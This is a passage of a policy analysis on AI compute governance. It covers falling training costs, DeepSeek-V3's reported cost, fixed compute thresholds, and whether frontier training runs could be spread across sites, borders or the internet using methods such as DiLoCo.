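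Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better as training runs get larger. The team compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 8 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a far larger advantage.

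If a small developer got only the gain found at small scale, its compute needs would fall about 1.5-fold a year, and the 750 chips would need almost 14 years to match Grok 4. But the small-scale experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights and at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 750-chip run is about two million times larger, so it already gets most of the transformer's benefit. The narrower risk for a haven is that future methods might help only near 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also cautions that the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

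Some direct evidence suggests that models trained with little compute have improved quickly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. These training runs were much smaller than the 750-chip run.

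The bias towards large scale may also partly reflect what developers chose to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing. Researchers who expected to stay at one megawatt would look for different methods.

### Do the methods become known?

A haven also has to learn the methods that lower costs. In 2019 OpenAI described how it designed and trained GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs.

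Mertens and colleagues tried to measure what a company's private knowledge is worth. Some developers got results that others in the same period would have needed up to 61 times more compute to match. Microsoft had the largest advantage, with small Phi models trained largely on text generated by other models. DeepSeek's advantage over the typical small developer was only 2.3-fold, which is surprisingly low for a company famous for efficiency and suggests that the measure favors small models tuned for tests. Even within one company, compute efficiency differed about 41-fold between the more and less efficient models.

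A haven's developer that is ten times less efficient than the best followers would be delayed by a further 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, 1.3 years if they fall sixfold and 0.8 years if they fall 16-fold. Hiring a few people who know the methods could therefore be worth more than multiplying the number of chips.

Costs may fall faster if AI systems take over more AI research, because methods could improve more quickly even with no new chips. Tadepalli modelled this and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. The companies that owned the AI systems would have the new methods first.

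### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a cheap model near the frontier. DeepSeek's technical report puts its training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

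The figure is plausible for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That implies 35 per cent chip utilisation, which is normal. The 750-chip cluster could repeat the run in about five months.

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of the machines, which DeepSeek owned. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips. A site of that size would cost about $60 million at Stargate UAE's cost per H100-equivalent. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's whole research effort used $25 million to $58 million of computing.

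V3 also provides a rough check on the estimates. It came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on the usual tests, with about a sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. The true rate must be higher because V3 was the better model.

Costs published since then are just as incomplete. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had spent $294,000 on the further training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1. MiniMax put the cost of reinforcement learning for its M1 model at about $535,000. Neither figure includes the cost of training the base model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as estimated by the usual formula, so its final training run probably cost about as much as V3's.

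European examples are fewer. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s but gave no cost. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its final run took about 6 million chip-hours, or $12 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Apertus took nearly twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek's V3 but is clearly weaker, partly because its makers chose a simpler design and respected website owners' objections to the use of their text. Good chips and able researchers therefore don't guarantee that a public project will match the best followers.

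### Wider access, same leaders

Falling costs help the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where everyone gets more performance for the same money. They imagine a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to train a model with some new ability. The medium-sized company does so later, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large company has more capable models.

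In practice, leading developers also increase their budgets, which widens the gap. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing about fivefold a year, the rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives, and methods improve sixfold a year, the 750-chip cluster would match the 2025 frontier in 2028 but the 2026 frontier only in 2030. Each year of frontier progress would add about 0.9 years to the delay, so a haven with a fixed stock of chips would fall further behind even as its own models improved.

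Mertens and colleagues reach a compatible result from their data, attributing 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to training compute and much less to private or shared methods.

Followers can catch up with leaders on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits almost perfectly for 20 years, so a larger budget no longer buys an advantage. The same could happen with a dangerous ability. If a model needs only a certain level of skill to help someone make a pathogen, a better model elsewhere matters little unless it helps with defence. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before followers catch up to prepare defences, by having leading developers test for dangerous abilities and share what they find. They expect this to work better against cyberattacks than in biology, where defence may be much harder than attack.

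So a haven that cannot reach the frontier can still reach any fixed level of capability after a delay. The growing gap between the haven and the frontier is reassuring for a government that fears losing its lead, but a government that fears one particular ability has perhaps two to five years after a frontier developer first achieves it before the haven does too, and less if the haven has more chips.

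### Fixed thresholds

Many AI rules, such as the EU AI Act's duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's since-revoked executive order, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Regulators like such thresholds because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts but can test its abilities only afterwards.

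As budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Better methods also let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about 11 months, and with less than 10²⁵ after 2.2 years.

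According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer can also keep a capable model below a threshold by distilling a stronger model or by letting its own model compute for longer when it answers. The paper cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

A government that wants to supervise only the leading developers should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but one that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower it as methods improve. The AI Act allows either, since the European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate individual models below it.

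Lowering a threshold is much harder when the purpose is to stop training altogether. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,900 H100s and 5.5 MW. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the equivalent run two years later needs about 110 chips and 0.15 MW, about as much power as a large shop uses. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that control through compute would probably be infeasible once someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. He therefore wants any international limit on training to restrict research into more efficient methods as well. Inspectors would have to track researchers and interview them about their work, and he concedes that researchers could undermine this by moving to a state that refuses to cooperate. A haven for such research would need offices and a modest number of chips, which almost any country could provide.

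## Could one training run be spread across sites and borders?

A state with too few chips or too little power for a frontier run might combine its data centres with those of other states. People use "decentralised training" for two very different ways of spreading a run across sites. A company can link a few large data centres with dedicated optical fibre and run them almost as one machine, or hundreds of small owners can contribute chips over the ordinary internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that policy discussions often confuse the two, and reserve "decentralised" for runs without a central coordinator.

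Leading developers already train at several linked sites. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. No frontier developer appears to have announced a run split between countries.

### Why sites have to exchange updates

The simplest way to divide a run is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. At each step, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site computes a gradient, a list of how every weight should change to fit its share of the text better. The sites average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

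Without the exchange, the copies would diverge, and the developer would end up with several models, each trained on a fraction of the data. But a gradient contains one number for every weight, so a large model produces an enormous amount of data to exchange at every step. In the standard method, the sites also wait for one another, so one slow or broken site delays all the rest.

### A 10 GW run at 23 American sites

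To test how far data parallelism can extend over fibre, Epoch AI designed a training run too large for any one place. It found 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. Data centres beside the plants could draw 10 GW in total, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. In 100 days, the data centres could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch's hypothetical model would have 72 trillion weights and train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

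The sites should spend no more than 5 per cent as long on exchanging updates as on computing:

- Number of steps: 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million
- Computing time per step: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds
- Time allowed for each exchange: about 250 milliseconds
- Data to send: 72 trillion weights × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand trillion bits)
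- Time needed at 6 petabits per second (Pbps): about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 for the signal to travel round the ring

The developer cannot gain time just by using larger batches, because beyond a certain size extra text barely improves the gradient. The 1.1 billion token figure is an extrapolation from much smaller runs, so the required speed is uncertain.

The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion cost of the buildings, excluding chips. At worst, the run would take five days longer than at a single site.

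Epoch nevertheless expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can find enough power for it. Long-distance links can fail, training across sites needs more complicated software, and every site needs its own permits. A future training method might also need more communication than a long-distance link can carry. Utilities, however, would rather supply several hundred megawatts to each of many sites than 10 GW to one, because they could more easily find new customers for the power if an AI company went bankrupt.

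The links companies have announced are far more modest. In July 2026, the Israeli networking company DriveNets said it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart at 111 terabits per second (Tbps), about a fiftieth of the speed in Epoch's design (DriveNets, 2026). It called this the first commercial deployment of its kind, but that is a vendor's claim about its own product. Nvidia has tried training a 340-billion-weight model across data centres 1,000 km apart, and its *NCCL Deep Dive* describes how the company's standard communication software now supports several sites. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing similar networks because single sites are running short of power and cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

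### Crossing a border or an ocean

Neighbouring countries could copy Epoch's design, but linking sites across an ocean would be harder, mainly because of bandwidth. MAREA, a cable between Virginia and Spain, can carry 200 Tbps, a thirtieth of what each link in the 10 GW design needs. Distance matters less, because a signal travels the cable's 6,600 km in about 33 milliseconds, which would still leave time for the sites to exchange data.

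A run of Grok 4's size needs much less capacity. On Epoch's assumptions, a run with a hundredth of the compute would train a model with a tenth of the weights, and each step would take about 3.2 times as long. The required capacity therefore falls about 32-fold, to 190 Tbps. That would take up nearly all of MAREA's capacity, but on land it needs only four fibre pairs. At Epoch's prices, a 1,000 km link would cost about $54 million, compared with roughly $6 billion for the data centres, so two neighbouring countries with enough chips between them could easily afford it.

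Where nobody can lay enough fibre, the sites can exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, and the sites then average how far the copies have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared weights at the start of the round, and θ_m is site m's weights at the end of it. The method treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, keeping some of the direction of earlier updates. Each site then starts another round from the new shared weights.

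DiLoCo's inventors found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, Epoch AI reports. If exchanges happen 1/500th as often, each can take 500 times as long for the same total delay. The 10 GW run would then need links of about 12 Tbps instead of 6 Pbps, and MAREA could carry 16 times that. The sites would pause for about a minute and a half every 40 minutes. A run of Grok 4's size would need only about 0.4 Tbps.

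A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids most of the pause by sending one part of the model at a time while training continues. Even the 10 GW run would need only about 0.5 Tbps if it sent its updates at a steady rate over the 40 minutes.

DiLoCo produces a somewhat worse model for the same compute. Research cited by Epoch found that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites has the same proportional effect, two sites need about 14 per cent more compute to match a single site, and 23 sites need about 80 per cent more. In the 10 GW design, the extra compute would cost far more than the fibre, so DiLoCo makes most sense for a few sites that are very far apart. These measurements come from models much smaller than those at the frontier.

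Google has since removed the need for sites to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program, the "syncer", that collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. It gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data, and a group that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single group did useful work 40 per cent of the time, even when it could continue without its broken machines. When the chips were split into sixteen groups, this rose to 86 per cent.

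The failures were simulated, and Google's real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google trained one of them, with 12 billion weights, across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The model is small by current standards, and Google controlled every site.

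### Training over the internet

Home internet connections are far slower. Epoch calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, ordinary data parallelism would need about eight days for each update to a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, and 5,000 years for the whole run. Even if updates were exchanged 500 times less often, the run would still take about ten years.

Developers therefore compress the updates as well. They can write each number with fewer bits (quantisation) or send only the largest changes (sparsification). To limit the resulting error, each machine records what it left out and adds it to later updates.

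Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on machines on several continents, using DiLoCo to exchange 8-bit updates every 100 steps. The model has 10 billion weights and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. The machines worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, according to Epoch.

The largest run of this type with full published results trained the model Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Contributors could join and leave without approval. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, so few can have been hobbyists. Up to 20 took part in each round, and at least 70 over the whole run.

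Each contributor compressed its updates 146-fold, from 32 bits per weight to an average of 0.22. From every block of 4,096 weight changes, it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. An automatic validator tested the contributions on samples of text, rejected those that looked useless or copied, and helped determine who earned rewards on a blockchain.

Lidin and colleagues report that contributors spent 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of computing, although the model is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. They say the 70 seconds assumes download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. But each contributor had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The limit may apply to each of a contributor's eight chips, in which case the run needed business-grade rather than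 household connections.

The finished model matches good models from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained with about 1.8 times as much compute. It did worse than Llama 2 on tests of common-sense reasoning. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on MMLU. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-weight model trained over the internet, scored 24.2, no better than guessing among four answers.

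Consumer hardware can contribute if each machine holds only part of the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that in 2026 Pluralis Research, a start-up, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model this way over 40 days, using 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards. They divided the model into seven groups of layers and compressed the signals passing between them about a hundredfold. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100s.

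The table estimates each run's compute with the usual formula.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's estimated compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |

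0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record, saying it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. Its announcement does not give the number of training tokens, so nobody can work out how much compute the run used. A large model trained on little text can take less compute than a small one trained on a lot. The company has begun a public retraining and promises to release the weights.

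### Reinforcement learning travels more easily

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because the machines that generate attempts only receive new weights from time to time and send back text, without exchanging gradients.

In the asynchronous version, these machines keep working with weights that are a few steps out of date, often two to five, while they wait for the next set. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 nodes. The method's effect on quality is unclear. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though distributing the training may not have been the cause.

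A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 13 minutes to download over a 10-gigabit business connection. Developers could therefore generate attempts for reinforcement learning in countries that have chips but no special fibre. If a project divided its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as with Grok 4, and used four times as much compute for generating attempts as for updating weights, as with INTELLECT-2, about 40 per cent of its compute could run at widely scattered sites. INTELLECT-3 nevertheless used a single cluster.

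### Is the internet catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch concluded that training over the internet was probably technically feasible at frontier scale, but unlikely to reach that scale this decade. The largest internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would take about five and a half years to catch up.

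Epoch's main doubt was whether volunteers and small firms could assemble enough chips. It compared internet training with two older networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could buy roughly a gigawatt of AI hardware, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin's contributors earn a currency that people already want, while contributors to an AI network have to believe that a future model will be worth something.

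Growth seems to have slowed since then. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and no larger run with published details appears to have followed by December 2026. At full participation, the network that trained Covenant-72B processed about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes, which took about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of Epoch's earlier estimate. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take about 200 years.

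Supporters see the same runs as the beginning of a revolution. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) compares big data centres to the mainframes that personal computers displaced, and argues that contributors' machines are already paid for and sit where power is available. The comparison shows that small machines can displace large ones, but not that they will here. Personal computers succeeded by doing different work cheaply, whereas these networks must do the same enormous calculation as the data centres, with slower links. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies with far more chips can also use any method that improves internet training.

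### What would a group of havens gain?

Linking sites would help most with electricity. Three sites of 50 MW, each below the Dutch limit of 70 MW, could together supply the 150 MW that a run of Grok 4's size needs on recent chips. Linking also weakens the objection to spreading the EU's gigafactories over many countries, since two of the largest would together have just enough chips for such a run.

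But linking sites doesn't reduce the number of chips the partners need. They still need 195,000 H100-equivalents between them, or about 222,000 if two distant sites use DiLoCo. If each state could get only 10,000 diverted chips, at least 20 states would have to take part, and the losses from using so many sites would raise the number further. Using small sites also wouldn't help them serve Chinese developers without triggering the export rules, because BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres.

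Every additional country also brings another government that can interfere. In data parallelism each site holds the whole model, so any host could copy it, and the project would be only as secure as its weakest site. The partners would have to agree on who may use the model and what happens if one of them changes its laws. Cable owners outside the project may also have a say. Microsoft and Meta, for example, are among the owners of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

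In return, the project would no longer depend on a single host country. With Google's newer method, a run could continue, though more slowly, if one country closed its site or an attack destroyed it. A developer worried about drone attacks in the Gulf might value this highly. To stop the run, a government would have to persuade several host countries instead of one, or cut off chip supplies to all of them.

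### Who can find a scattered run, and who answers for it?

Large linked sites remain fairly easy to detect. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier run, even across many locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and the trenches needed for so much fibre are hard to hide. Their argument is weaker when sites rarely exchange data, since DiLoCo can run over existing cables. According to the article, reinforcement learning may also reduce the need for both large sites and new fibre.

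Smaller sites are harder to recognise from space, and sites that rarely exchange data leave less of a pattern in network traffic. Any one operator's records may also show little. Kryś and colleagues describe the risk of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. Cloud companies could detect some of this by checking customers' identities and sharing information, but the researchers say work on such checks is progressing too slowly. Detection would be even harder across borders, because each company answers to a different government and privacy laws may limit what it can share.

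It may also be unclear who is responsible. A company that links its own data centres is clearly the developer, wherever those sites are. In an open network, one group writes the software, others supply chips, and a validator decides whose work counts. If the participants coordinate everything among themselves, there may be no one a government can order to stop. Kryś and colleagues said in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised.

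The 2026 runs still relied on central services that a government could act against. Contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. The Pluralis network has a single "Authorizer" that admits new machines, and Pluralis hosts the services that save the model's progress. Avraham and colleagues say that no single participant ever holds all the weights, but Pluralis could probably have assembled them from the saved parts.

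A small state might therefore host the coordinator rather than the chips. Several blockchain projects already have foundations in Switzerland or the Cayman Islands, and an AI network could register a foundation in a permissive country at little cost. This would give the haven authority over the organisation's officers and perhaps its money. Other governments could still forbid contributors in their own countries to take part, but hundreds of small machines would be much harder to find than one data centre.

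Epoch concludes that training over the internet limits which models a government can control by regulating large sites. Models trained this way are currently weak. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But a network as large as Folding@home could exceed that threshold, and better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

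Chip controls would still matter, because low-communication methods change where the chips can be without reducing the number needed. DiLoCo reduces communication between sites, but each site still needs fast machines to train its own copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules should pay more attention to memory speed and to the connections between chips inside a server.
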